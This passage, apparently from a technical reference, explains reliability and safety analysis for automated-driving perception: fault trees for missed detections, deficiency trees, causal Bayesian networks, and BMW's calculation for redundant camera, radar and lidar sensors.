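The tree marks the last link as a logical implication because 19 misses do not necessarily cause the event above. For example, a detector that missed the car in every second frame would miss it 75 times, but a tracker that can bridge nine misses in a row would never lose it. This simplification can make the network look more dangerous than it is, but limiting how often the bottom event occurs also limits how often the top one does.

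With more than one kind of error, the chain becomes a branching tree. If the car underestimates its own speed, the rule brakes too gently. This is fairly harmless because the rule keeps correcting the braking as the obstacle gets closer. Braking 14% too weakly, which results from a speed estimate about 7% too low, makes the car overshoot its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even with half the required braking, the overshoot is less than 2 metres, which is within the planned gap of 5 metres.

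Czarnecki and Kuwajima put three cases under the top event: too many misses with a good speed estimate, a bad speed estimate with few misses, and both together. If the two kinds of error are independent and rare, the probability of the top event is roughly the sum of their probabilities. Analysts have to recalculate the limit on misses for the largest speed error that still counts as normal, since a car that brakes slightly too gently can tolerate fewer interruptions. Independence is plausible when a lidar detects the obstacle and a wheel sensor measures the speed. For two sensors that both look at the road, Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend a pattern that covers simultaneous misses directly.

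### From a pattern to a requirement on the network

The backward analysis stops at the detector, because nobody can write down which images make a neural network miss a car 19 times. The team instead sets an upper limit on how often the pattern may occur and tests the network against it. The rate of the pattern is

probability of the pattern in one approach × number of approaches per kilometre

Suppose a team allows one such collision in 10 million kilometres and, as in the 2021 case, expects a stopped car every 500 metres. That distance includes 20 million approaches, so the pattern may occur in at most one of them. This limit follows from the approaching car's braking and the tracker's behaviour. Unlike the 95% requirement for stop signs, it rules out a network that performs well on average but never detects one particular vehicle.

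Verifying the limit is much harder than deriving it. To show with 95% confidence that the pattern occurs in fewer than one approach in 20 million, the team would need about 60 million recorded approaches without an occurrence. It could calculate the probability from the miss rate per frame, as Salay and colleagues did, but that again assumes independence between frames. A better compromise would be to measure how long misses last and fit a model that includes persistence, though the longest misses, which matter most, are also the rarest in the data.

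Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose dividing the approaches by vehicle type, position, road layout and weather, and estimating the rate in each group. They argue that a team does not need to identify the triggering conditions that ISO 21448 asks for. A network may miss a car because of the background or some image noise that nobody can describe, and the risk depends only on how often this happens. This argument is sound for estimating risk if each group contains enough different vehicles, because ten thousand frames of the same ten cars give hardly any information about other cars. To reduce the risk, developers still need some idea of the cause, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing it would help with repairs and strengthen the safety case.

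If the rate is too high, the team can improve the network, make the rest of the system more tolerant of errors (for instance with a larger safety margin), or exclude the difficult conditions from the operational design domain.

### A check against real driving software

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared their model with WISE-ADS, the Waterloo group's driving software, in a detailed simulator. The software has a lidar detector based on a neural network, a tracker and a rule-based planner. Earlier tests had shown that the simulated braking closely resembled the real car's, a 2015 Lincoln MKZ.

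They first adjusted the model to the car's braking, acceleration and reaction times. The model then predicted that 7 missed frames would be safe in addition to the 9 that the tracker bridges, for a total of 16. In the simulator, they deleted the stopped car from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, starting at the moment the model identified as worst. They repeated each test 100 times.

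| Consecutive missed frames | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | Safe according to the model |
| 23 | No collisions in 100 runs |
| 24 | Collisions in 17% of runs |
| 27 | Collisions in all runs |

The model was conservative. Czarnecki and Kuwajima attribute the gap mainly to its assumption that the car accelerates at its maximum rate whenever it stops detecting the obstacle, which the real software did not do. They base the requirement on the simulator and limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames.

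This choice gives up some of the certainty that the model provided. A hundred runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of such runs end in a collision. The simulations also covered only unbroken series of misses at a single moment, so the limit of 24 still depends on the model being right about which series is worst. The difference between the limits matters if the network misses 5% of frames independently, because 24 misses in 56 frames are then about twenty million times less likely than 17. If the network instead misses an unusual car throughout the approach, it exceeds both limits, so the choice makes no difference.

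### What the model costs and what it leaves out

The 500 simulations took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, or 54 seconds each. Misses can be distributed over 56 frames in 2⁵⁶ ways, about 7 × 10¹⁶, which is too many to simulate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search with random sequences would have needed orders of magnitude more runs to reach a similar result, but they did not run one. They also do not report how long they spent building and calibrating the model, which probably took longer than the simulations. Search methods such as DriveFI's select faults more effectively than random sampling does and would be a fairer comparison.

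The limit on misses also changes with the assumptions about the car. The equations for the 15 m/s approach give these values when one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | Shortest dangerous interruption | Limit in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.97 s | 19 |
| Maximum braking of 4 m/s², as on a slippery road | 1.73 s | 17 |
| Planned gap of 2 metres | 1.25 s | 12 |
| Car holds its speed during the interruption | 2.96 s | 29 |

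A slippery road makes little difference here because the car is already slow at the worst moment. The planned gap and the car's reaction to a lost object matter far more, and both are settings that a software update could change. After such an update, the team would have to recalculate the limit and retest the same network against it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that the results are only as good as the models, which someone has to maintain.

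They also applied the approach to other scenes, including a slower vehicle merging in front, a vehicle ahead braking hard, and a junction where the car must give way. These scenes revealed two more useful error patterns, which were an unbroken series of errors and a series at the very start of a scene. All the behaviours they modelled concern speed or giving way. They leave steering errors to future work and expect that complicated traffic or emergency manoeuvres will often require simulation instead of equations.

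### What counts as an error in prediction and planning

A detector's output is wrong if it differs from what is on the road. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that prediction and planning have no such ground truth. An oncoming car may turn or drive straight, and a good predictor allows for both. They give excluding a plausible turn as an example of a prediction error.

Developers can only judge whether a turn was plausible in a single case, but over many cases they can check the predicted probabilities against how often cars turned. If a predictor gives 1,000 oncoming cars a 10% chance of turning and 300 of them turn, its probabilities are wrong. A predictor can easily pass this test and still be of little use to the planner, for example by giving every car the average probability of turning.

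For a fault tree, a team could use recorded drives and count a time step as an error if the path the other car later took had a predicted probability below, say, 1%. The error pattern would then be "true path missing in at least k of n steps", similar to the one for the detector. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and the team would have to inject such errors to find out how many the planner can tolerate.

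Planning errors need a different reference. ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy from a value that is true, specified or theoretically correct, and for a planner the specified value is the useful one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest judging plans by their quality or by how far they depart from a desired policy. In the braking example, that policy is the formula for the required deceleration. A learned planner that brakes earlier and harder than the formula departs from it without endangering the car's occupants, although it might endanger a driver behind. The analysis therefore has to establish which departures are hazardous, as it did when it showed that half the required braking was still enough.

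The policy itself can also be inadequate. In one of Piazzoni and colleagues' tests, Apollo failed to safely handle a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road even when it received the pedestrian's exact position, so the failure lay in the decision-making. The same test works for a learned planner. If the car behaves dangerously when given a correct list of objects, improving the detector will not help.

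With a learned planner, the backward analysis stops earlier. The team can still work out from the physics of the approach that braking must not fail in 19 or more of 150 steps, but it can no longer derive the limit for the detector. That derivation relied on a rule that brakes correctly while the car is tracked and stops braking whenever the car disappears. A learned planner might keep braking for a car that has vanished from the list, or ignore one that is still on it. Developers can inject misses and observe how the planner responds, but these tests cover only some cases and cannot prove how it will behave in others. Retraining may also change its behaviour.

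Conventional planners are easier to analyse. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) examines a system whose planner repeatedly solves equations for the best trajectory. In one example, the triggering condition is a slower vehicle on a bend, which the radar detects late because its field of view is too narrow. The analyst can trace the effect of the late detection through the system because each element has a stated function and passes on values with a known meaning.

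PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a similar search in its safety framework. Its engineers start from an unsafe action and look for the cause in the environment, the sensors or the control algorithm. The sensors may be working perfectly while the software's model of the scene is wrong. Engineers can find such an error only if the software represents that model in a form they can read.

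End-to-end systems, in which neural networks do nearly all the processing from sensor data to trajectory, often lack such a form. Even when developers divide them into modules, the modules may exchange long lists of numbers without a defined meaning. An analyst cannot specify "stopped car missed in 24 of 56 frames" for an interface that has no entry for a car. Additional networks can translate some of the numbers back into objects, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that the translation is incomplete, so analysts cannot fully model the flow of cause and effect. The limit on braking interruptions therefore applies to the system as a whole, and the team has to test the entire system against it.

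## Adding performance limitations to fault trees and Bayesian networks

A limit such as 19 missed frames in 150 specifies how many misses the car can tolerate, but not which road conditions cause them. Suppose a detector misses a cyclist at dusk even though none of its parts has failed. An analyst can enter "camera branch misses the cyclist" as a basic event in an ordinary fault tree. However, that event also covers a failed chip, and the tree has no separate place for dusk or the weakness it exposes.

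Marc Zeller of Siemens added new kinds of events to the fault tree. Researchers at Bosch and several German institutes replaced the tree with a Bayesian network, which can describe conditions that make a miss more likely without making it certain.

### Deficiencies and mitigations

Zeller's method builds on component fault trees, which replace one large tree with a small tree for each component. In each small tree, input failure modes describe what can go wrong with the data or power the component receives, and output failure modes describe what can go wrong with what it passes on. The usual basic events and gates lie between them. The analyst connects the trees the way the components are connected in the design. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) gives the example of two identical processors that share a power supply. The analyst models the processor once, uses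 the model twice, and connects both copies to the same power supply, so the calculation treats a power failure as one event rather than two independent ones.

In 2022 Zeller extended this to the Component Fault and Deficiency Tree. A deficiency is a functional insufficiency combined with its triggering condition, and a mitigation is a measure against a failure or a deficiency. In a Siemens patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), an OR gate joins a hardware failure and a deficiency of the learning algorithm. An AND gate then joins the result to the mitigation, a robustness check that runs during operation. For the cyclist, such a tree might look like this:

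- Output failure mode: the camera branch does not report the cyclist (OR)
  - Input failure mode: the camera delivers no image
  - An error goes unnoticed (AND)
    - The detector's output lacks the cyclist (OR)
      - F: a hardware fault corrupts the output
      - D: the detector is weak at low contrast, and it is dusk
    - M: the robustness check raises no alarm

M must represent the failure of the check because it is under an AND gate. The minimal cut sets are {no image}, {F, M} and {D, M}, so in this tree a working check catches hardware faults as well as dusk. If the check only recognises dark or unusual images, F belongs directly under the top OR gate, where it is a cut set by itself.

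Logically, D and M are ordinary basic events. Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021) had already stated in *PANORover* that a component fault tree can represent both failures and insufficiencies. The new labels mainly help with bookkeeping. An analyst can use them to list every deficiency and the measures against it in a table much like an FMEA, and to search for deficiencies that several components share. One measure suggested in the patent against misread stop signs is a second camera. If both cameras feed the same network, it may misread the images from both at dusk. The search will find this shared weakness only if the analyst has entered it as one event.

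### A toy car and a driverless train

Zeller and colleagues use the PANORover, a remote-controlled toy vehicle, as their case study. It brakes or slows down by itself for obstacles and traffic signs, even against the driver's commands. They describe infrared sensors that measure short distances, a neural network that finds signs and more distant objects in the camera image, and fusion software that combines the results for the planner.

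Zeller's 2023 presentation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, started from two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. Zeller built a fault tree for each component in the design model, working back from the actuators to the sensors, and used the minimal cut sets to look for places without sufficient mitigation. According to Zeller, different experts could write the trees for different components, and a team could reuse them in other projects. The case study shows that the method is workable, but not whether the extended tree reveals problems that an ordinary one would miss.

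One open problem Zeller listed was that combining a weakness and its triggering condition in one event is sometimes too coarse. For example, dusk may expose weaknesses in two cameras and the driver, but an analyst can represent it as a shared cause only if it is a separate event. Another problem was that no approach for quantifying deficiencies was available yet. The patent, by contrast, describes assigning probabilities to deficiencies and applying the usual algorithms. Those algorithms are available, but a team still has to find the probabilities to put into them.

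*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes one way to obtain failure probabilities for classifiers. It uses a fault tree to break down a safety target for the whole system into targets for its components. It then estimates how often the classifier will be wrong on a random input, from how often each kind of input occurs in use and how easily small changes to the input cause errors. The case studies are underwater and ground robots. The method gives a deficiency one overall probability, not broken down by cause.

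Siemens also took part in safe.trAIn, a €23 million project on a driverless regional train, and Zeller presented the trees as a way to assess its obstacle detection. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that the project based its safety argument on a list of concerns about AI and tried to show that it had mitigated each one. The project could not show this for unreliable behaviour in rare situations or for the gap between synthetic and real data, and it did not address uncertainty. Cut sets alone would not reveal a weak mitigation, because it looks the same as a strong one in a tree without numbers.

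### Fog, contrast and a missed cyclist

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node with two or more states, such as no fog, light fog and dense fog. An arrow from fog to contrast means that the conditional probability table for contrast has a row for each level of fog.

Take a car with a camera and a lidar. Fog lowers the contrast of the camera image, low contrast makes the camera branch more likely to miss a cyclist, and fog also affects the lidar directly. All the numbers in this example are invented:

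| Fog | Share of encounters | Probability of low contrast | Probability that the lidar branch misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 1% |
| Light | 8% | 40% | 5% |
| Dense | 2% | 90% | 30% |

The camera branch misses 1% of cyclists at good contrast and 20% at low contrast. In dense fog its miss rate is therefore

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 18.1%

The same calculation gives 8.6% for light fog and 1.95% without fog. When each fog level is weighted by how common it is, the camera branch misses 2.8% of all cyclists and the lidar branch misses 1.9%.

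An AND gate with independent inputs would multiply these two rates and give 0.053% for a miss by both. The network multiplies them separately for each level of fog:

0.9 × 0.0195 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.086 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.181 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16%

That is three times as high, and two thirds of it comes from the 2% of encounters in dense fog. The Bayesian network also gives the probability of a possible cause once a miss has been observed. If the camera branch has missed a cyclist, the probability of dense fog rises from 2% to 13%.

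AND and OR gates are poorly suited to this example because their inputs fully determine their outputs. An event such as "dense fog" under an OR gate would make every encounter in dense fog a miss. An analyst can avoid this by adding helper events, such as "dense fog hides the cyclist from the lidar", with a separate one for each sensor and each level of fog. With five or six conditions, the tree becomes hard to read, while the network needs only one table per node.

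### A lidar detector on European motorways

In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis written with Bosch, Adee (2023) applied this idea to real recordings. Adee argues that fault trees suit open roads poorly because conditions such as bad weather and a wet road are not independent. Adee also objects that teams usually build a tree once and rarely update it with test data.

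The test car had four lidars on its roof, and a neural network used their data to detect other cars, mostly on motorways. Two lidar experts and two safety researchers drew the first graph. It had seven nodes, and a missed car depended directly on three of them:

- Occlusion: another object hides part of the car.
- Truncation: the car is partly outside the sensor's field of view.
- Reflection: the road surface reflects the laser light.

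Reflection depended on the light and on whether the road was wet, and both depended on the weather. An analyst can therefore follow a path from rain to a wet road, to reflections and to a missed car.

Adee calculated the probabilities by counting how often the detector missed cars. If it missed 12 of 40 largely hidden cars, for example, the table entry would be 30%. Adee divided the surroundings into cells 20 metres long and 10 metres wide and filled in separate tables for each, because missing a nearby car is usually more dangerous than missing a distant one. The detector missed more cars at a distance and many more when they were largely hidden. Reflections had hardly any effect. Rain had only a small effect, which Adee attributes to the recordings containing only light rain.

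The most useful part of the thesis is its search for triggering conditions that the experts had overlooked. Adee filled in the tables from 80% of the data and looked for surprises in the rest. Adee counted a car as surprising if, according to the tables, at most 5% of the training examples were at least as improbable as the car's outcome (missed or detected). If more than 5% of the cars in a scene were surprising, Adee flagged the scene and experts looked for an explanation.

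They could suggest a new condition in about half of the scenes flagged for missed cars. Traffic density and vehicle size came up most often, 20 times each. In five scenes the explanation was cars loaded on a trailer, and in eight it was a labelling error, which is a fault in the test and not a condition of the road. Adee then changed the graph and checked whether the number of flagged scenes fell:

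| Change to the graph | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving) affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Type of road affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

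Whether road type matters remained unclear because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from urban roads. (Elsewhere in the thesis, the dataset has roughly 20,000 points.) Adee tested only conditions that were labelled and occurred fairly often, so vehicle size went untested, although the experts had suggested it as often as traffic density. A fall in flagged scenes also shows only that a variable helps to predict misses, so traffic density could simply coincide with the real cause.

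### Observing and intervening

In Adee's revised graph, heavy traffic hides cars and also makes the detector miss more of them for other reasons. Cars that are mostly hidden are therefore more common in scenes that are already difficult, so their high miss rate is not entirely due to being hidden. Traffic density is a confounder, a shared cause of hidden cars and missed detections.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) addresses this problem with methods developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from cause to effect. An analyst can then ask how often the detector misses objects that happen to be bright, or how often it would miss objects if someone made them bright. To answer the second question, the analyst sets the value of brightness and deletes the arrows that lead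 into it, as DriveFI does for an injected fault.

In their example, weather affects both the luminance of an object and the detector. It is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. At high luminance, the invented miss rates are 4% in sun, 8% in rain and 10.5% in snow. Most bright objects appear in sunshine, which accounts for 82.5% of them, so their observed miss rate is only 4.8%. If someone made every object bright, the weather would keep its usual mix:

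P(miss | do(luminance = high)) = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 5.85%

The "do" marks an intervention. The same calculation for all three levels, using their tables, gives:

| Luminance | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

High luminance has the lowest miss rate of the three levels in the observed data, but the highest when it is imposed. Gansch and colleagues apply this finding to software that adjusts the brightness of images before detection. A team that relied on the observed rates would brighten the images and raise the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting the images toward medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. Both results assume that brightening an image in software affects the detector in the same way as more light on the object. This is doubtful because software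 cannot restore detail missing from a dark image.

Adee found a larger difference in the lidar data. In one cell, 40 to 60 metres along the road and 30 to 40 metres to the side, the detector missed largely hidden cars with an observed probability of 0.79. Correcting for traffic density raised this to 0.95. Adee warns that with an acceptance limit of 0.8, a team using the uncorrected figure might wrongly judge the system safe enough.

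That conclusion is debatable. The observed figure is the right one for estimating how often customers' cars will miss hidden vehicles in the same mix of traffic, because customers will also meet hidden vehicles mainly in the traffic where those vehicles usually occur. The corrected figure estimates how much harm occlusion does by itself, which would be useful if the team wanted to change the amount of occlusion or move to a region with different traffic.

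### Ranking the causes of a miss

Gansch and colleagues also work through a system with two sensors, again with invented data. The first sensor misses more often when objects are small or hidden, and the second when objects are distant or traffic is heavy. Heavy traffic also hides more objects from the first sensor. Separately, the sensors miss about 1.5% and 1.2% of objects, while the combined system misses about 0.019%.

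Two measures rank the conditions. The relative causal effect is the miss rate with a condition imposed, divided by the rate with a harmless reference condition imposed. The risk reduction worth is the present miss rate divided by the rate if the reference condition always applied, so it also reflects how common the bad condition is. A snowstorm that multiplies misses by 20 but occurs in one encounter in 1,000 would have a relative causal effect of 20 and a risk reduction worth of only about 1.02.

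| Condition and reference | Relative causal effect | Risk reduction worth, by intervention | Risk reduction worth, by observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High traffic density, not low | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Distant object, not close | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Largely hidden object, not visible | 3.95 | 1.97 | 2.49 |
| Small object, not normal | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The last two columns differ only for occlusion, the only condition in the table with causes in the graph. The figure a team needs depends on the safety measure it is considering. Mounting the sensor higher, so that other vehicles hide fewer objects, changes occlusion but not the traffic. If it removed occlusion completely, misses would fall by a factor of 1.97. Restricting the operational design domain to scenes without occlusion only selects scenes, and those scenes also have lighter traffic, so the observed factor of 2.49 would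 apply.

A fault tree of the same system gives an infinite risk reduction worth for both traffic density and distance. In the tree, the top event requires the second sensor to miss an object, which happens only if traffic is heavy and the object is distant. The tree therefore implies that there would be no misses if traffic were not heavy. In the Bayesian network, the sensor can occasionally miss an object in any traffic, and misses fall by a factor of 3.59 when traffic is not heavy.

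Gansch and colleagues also impose conditions in pairs, which serves a similar purpose to cut sets. Heavy traffic and large occlusion together multiply misses by 32 compared with light traffic and full visibility. Small size and large occlusion multiply them by less than 10, because both mainly affect the first sensor and the second sensor can still detect the object.

Another calculation separates the two ways heavy traffic increases misses. Heavy traffic multiplies misses by 8.13 through the second sensor alone and by 1.19 through occlusion alone. Given these numbers, a team should improve the second sensor's performance in traffic before addressing hidden objects. An ordinary ranking of basic events would not reveal this, because it gives traffic density only one overall score.

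### What the data cannot settle

Gansch and colleagues prefer that experts draw the graph and that the probabilities come from data, because people are poor at estimating probabilities. But errors in the graph can be just as serious. If nobody had recorded the weather in the luminance example, the team would have had only the observed miss rates and would have brightened the images. More images of the same kind would have made the team more confident in the wrong answer.

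Data can reveal some errors in a graph. In Adee's graph, weather affects misses only through reflection. If so, the detector should miss cars with the same reflection, occlusion and truncation equally often in rain and in sunshine. Raindrops also scatter laser pulses directly, so with enough heavy rain in the data this check would probably fail, and the experts would have to add an arrow from weather to misses. Other errors cannot be found from the data, because two graphs with arrows in opposite directions can fit it equally well, and an unrecorded common cause can look exactly like a direct effect. Adee accepts that traffic density may act through a third variable that the graph lacks.

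To keep such gaps visible, Adee proposes tables with two entries in addition to "fail" and "success". "Fail or success" is for cases where the analyst cannot tell which will occur, and "unknown" is for things outside the model. Adee's example of an "unknown" is Volvo's animal detection, which could not handle the way kangaroos move. Experts have to choose the probability of "unknown", so the entry shows that the model is incomplete but does not measure how much is missing.

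Even with a correct graph, some combinations of conditions are too rare to estimate miss rates reliably. Adee's recordings cover 140 metres ahead and behind and 50 metres to each side, divided into 140 cells. With traffic density included, the table for missed cars has 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 rows for each cell, or 6,720 in total. The average is 3 or 30 cars per row, depending on which dataset size is correct. Even if the detector found all 30, its true miss rate could be almost 10%. Many rows have far fewer examples, and some of Adee's cells were empty. Correcting for traffic density makes this worse because it requires a miss rate for largely hidden cars in light traffic, where they are rare. Adee also points out that training and test data often come from the same places and times, which inflates the results.

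Gansch and colleagues leave validation with real data to future work and suggest simulated data as an intermediate step. Developers can test some of the arrows by carrying out the intervention. For example, they could brighten recorded images, run the detector again and compare its miss rate with the Bayesian network's prediction. They can't add traffic to a motorway recording this way, so testing the effect of traffic would need a simulator whose images affect the detector as real ones do.

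## Calculating the failure rate of redundant sensors at BMW

The Bayesian networks of Gansch and colleagues used invented data, and Adee's used recordings from a test car. BMW used similar methods to get a product approved and sold. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a March 2025 paper by Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors, describes the safety analysis behind the Personal Pilot L3. This Level 3 system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the person at the wheel read or watch a film.

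BMW introduced the system in March 2024 as a €6,000 option for the 7 Series. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW left it out of the 2026 facelift because it offered customers limited benefit and demand was weak. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that development continues.

Werling and colleagues chose their examples for clarity and warn that this makes the numbers somewhat less realistic. The figures below therefore illustrate the method and are not measurements of BMW's sensors.

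### One analysis for faults and insufficiencies

Werling and colleagues accept separate standards for faults (ISO 26262) and functional insufficiencies (ISO 21448) in cars whose driver has to watch the road. They use a lane-keeping system to explain why. No driver can control an extreme steering movement, but a simple limit on the steering force prevents it. Engineers can develop that limiter under ISO 26262 without complex perception software. The driver can correct a gentler drift out of the lane, so engineers can allow, for example, one such drift per 1,000 hours and use test drives to show that the system meets this target, as ISO 21448 suggests.

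At Level 3, the driver may be watching a film when the car starts to drift. The car is then safe only if it perceives the road correctly, which a limiter cannot ensure. For most hazardous behaviours of such a car, analysts cannot rule out any type of cause. Unnecessary braking, for instance, can result from a programming mistake, a flipped bit, a wrong classification or the remaining error of a tracking filter. Werling and colleagues argue that two separate analyses of the same behaviour duplicate work and can leave gaps in responsibility.

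They also object to the principle in ISO 26262 that developers resolve every error they identify. If a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre, intensive testing will always turn up violations. Developers can make these rarer but never eliminate them, so they need a way to decide when the violations are rare enough.

The merger is only partial. Werling and colleagues use one hazard analysis and one design for both kinds of cause, but they leave programming mistakes to the coding rules and tests of ISO 26262, because engineers have no accepted way to measure how likely such mistakes are. Random hardware failures go into a conventional fault tree or a similar calculation. The simulation covers only the risk from performance limits, so the total risk of the car is somewhat higher.

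Faults and insufficiencies are hard to separate in redundant systems. Under ISO 26262, a team may develop redundant channels to a lower integrity level if each channel fulfils the safety requirement by itself. A camera channel that occasionally misses a pedestrian does not fulfil it, so all three sensor channels in BMW's example keep the original integrity level, even though two fault-free channels would outvote one with a software fault.

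### Two detections out of three

In the paper's main example, a car uses a camera, a radar and a lidar to detect pedestrians, and brakes if at least two of the sensors detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians.

Dividing misses by encounters would give the best sensor a miss rate of zero, which 1,000 encounters cannot establish. Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate instead. It treats every miss rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first and then takes the data into account. For f misses in n encounters, the expected miss rate is

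(f + 1) / (n + 2)

which gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002.

Braking fails if any two sensors miss the same pedestrian. In a fault tree, this is a 2-out-of-3 gate, and each pair of sensors is a minimal cut set. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Each of the three products includes the case in which all three sensors miss, so the formula subtracts two of these three counts. With the numbers filled in,

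p = (2 + 3 + 6)/1002² − 12/1002³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

or one failure in about 91,000 encounters. Simple proportions would have given 2 × 10⁻⁶, less than a fifth of that, because they treat the best sensor as perfect.

The voting rule is a compromise between missed pedestrians and false alarms. The same three miss rates give these results for other rules:

| Detections needed to brake | Probability that the car fails to brake | False detections needed for unnecessary braking |
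|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |
| 3 | 6 × 10⁻³ | 3 |

A team could also test the whole car as a black box and record only whether it stops. It would then need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, about 100 times as many as when testing the sensors separately. This saving comes entirely from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian, the 1,000 encounters contain no failure of the whole system. As a black-box test, they would support an estimate of only 1/1002, about 90 times as high as the estimate that assumes independence.

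### What one shared cause adds

Suppose each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and 10% of these misses have a cause that affects all three sensors at once, such as a van that hides the person. (This is this reference's own illustration, not BMW's.) The shared cause alone makes braking fail in

0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

of encounters, about nine times the entire result above. Voting is no help when all three sensors are wrong together. Even if developers eliminated the other 90% of the misses, the total would fall by only about 2%.

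Reliability engineers use the term beta factor for the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. Werling and colleagues mention models of this kind but note that failures are too rare to estimate the parameters easily. In this illustration, the shared cause would have to account for less than 1.1% of one sensor's misses to add no more than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate. To show that with 95% confidence, a team would have to examine about 270 misses by one sensor and find that none had a shared cause. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting them would take 270,000 encounters. The team would need just as many to show directly, with the same confidence, that the car fails to brake in fewer than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, so checking for independence can require as much testing as the calculation saved.

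A team therefore has to rely partly on engineering arguments for independence. In its example, BMW uses three different sensor principles, trains each channel's networks on a separate dataset and checks the shared development tools for errors. These measures are sensible but do not remove every shared cause. For example, radar and lidar software can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background.

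*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in sensors that observe the surroundings, includes other causes that redundancy may not cover. Software can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them. Wrong calibration can shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work, so checking each sensor separately would probably not reveal the error.

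### Correlated errors in neural networks

Experiments can partly answer how much separate training data help. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs, and measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together.

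| Training data of the two networks | Correlation for letters | Correlation for photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

Changing a network's architecture or its random starting weights made hardly any difference. Using separate data lowered the correlation, but also lowered average accuracy on letters from about 91.2% to 89.7%. One can calculate from these figures that both networks were wrong on about 6.5% of letters with the same data and 6.4% with separate data. The lower correlation brought almost no benefit because each network made more errors. Two independent networks with 91.2% accuracy would both be wrong on only 0.8% of letters.

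Gottschalk and colleagues also added a penalty for shared errors to the loss function. The strongest penalty reduced the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell to about 72%. Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When five networks each received views of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation was 0.24 without any penalty. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar, which differ from one another much more than two views of a digit do.

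Even a weak correlation matters when failures are rare. If two sensors each have a small miss rate p and their misses have a correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is approximately

ρp + p²

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the value for independent sensors. In BMW's example, a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors could raise the result from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to as much as 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, which agrees with the count of shared misses above.

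### Screening the influence factors

Werling and colleagues look for the conditions that affect the sensors and include them in the model, rather than trying to measure one overall correlation. In their main scenario, a car has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the BMW's lane. The vehicle ahead steers around it, and the BMW has to brake for the stopped car.

Experts first list everything that could affect the distance at which a sensor detects the stopped car. Engineers then stage the scene on a test track with each factor at a low and a high level. They keep the recordings so they can run later software versions on the same data. Finally, they use statistical regression to estimate the effect of each factor and decide which ones to keep.

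The paper compares two test plans for four factors: the stopped car's sideways position, its angle, the BMW's speed, and rain.

| | One factor changed at a time | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Different combinations | 5 | 16 |
| Test runs | 100 | 96 |
| Effects found | Position, speed | Position, speed, angle, angle together with speed |

Werling and colleagues generated the data for this comparison from a formula, so the right answer is known. If a is the angle and s the speed, each −1 when low and +1 when high, the terms that contain the angle are

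−2a − 2as

The two terms cancel at low speed, so the angle has no effect there, but at high speed they add up to −4a, which is a large effect. The first plan varied the angle only at low speed, so it could not reveal this effect.

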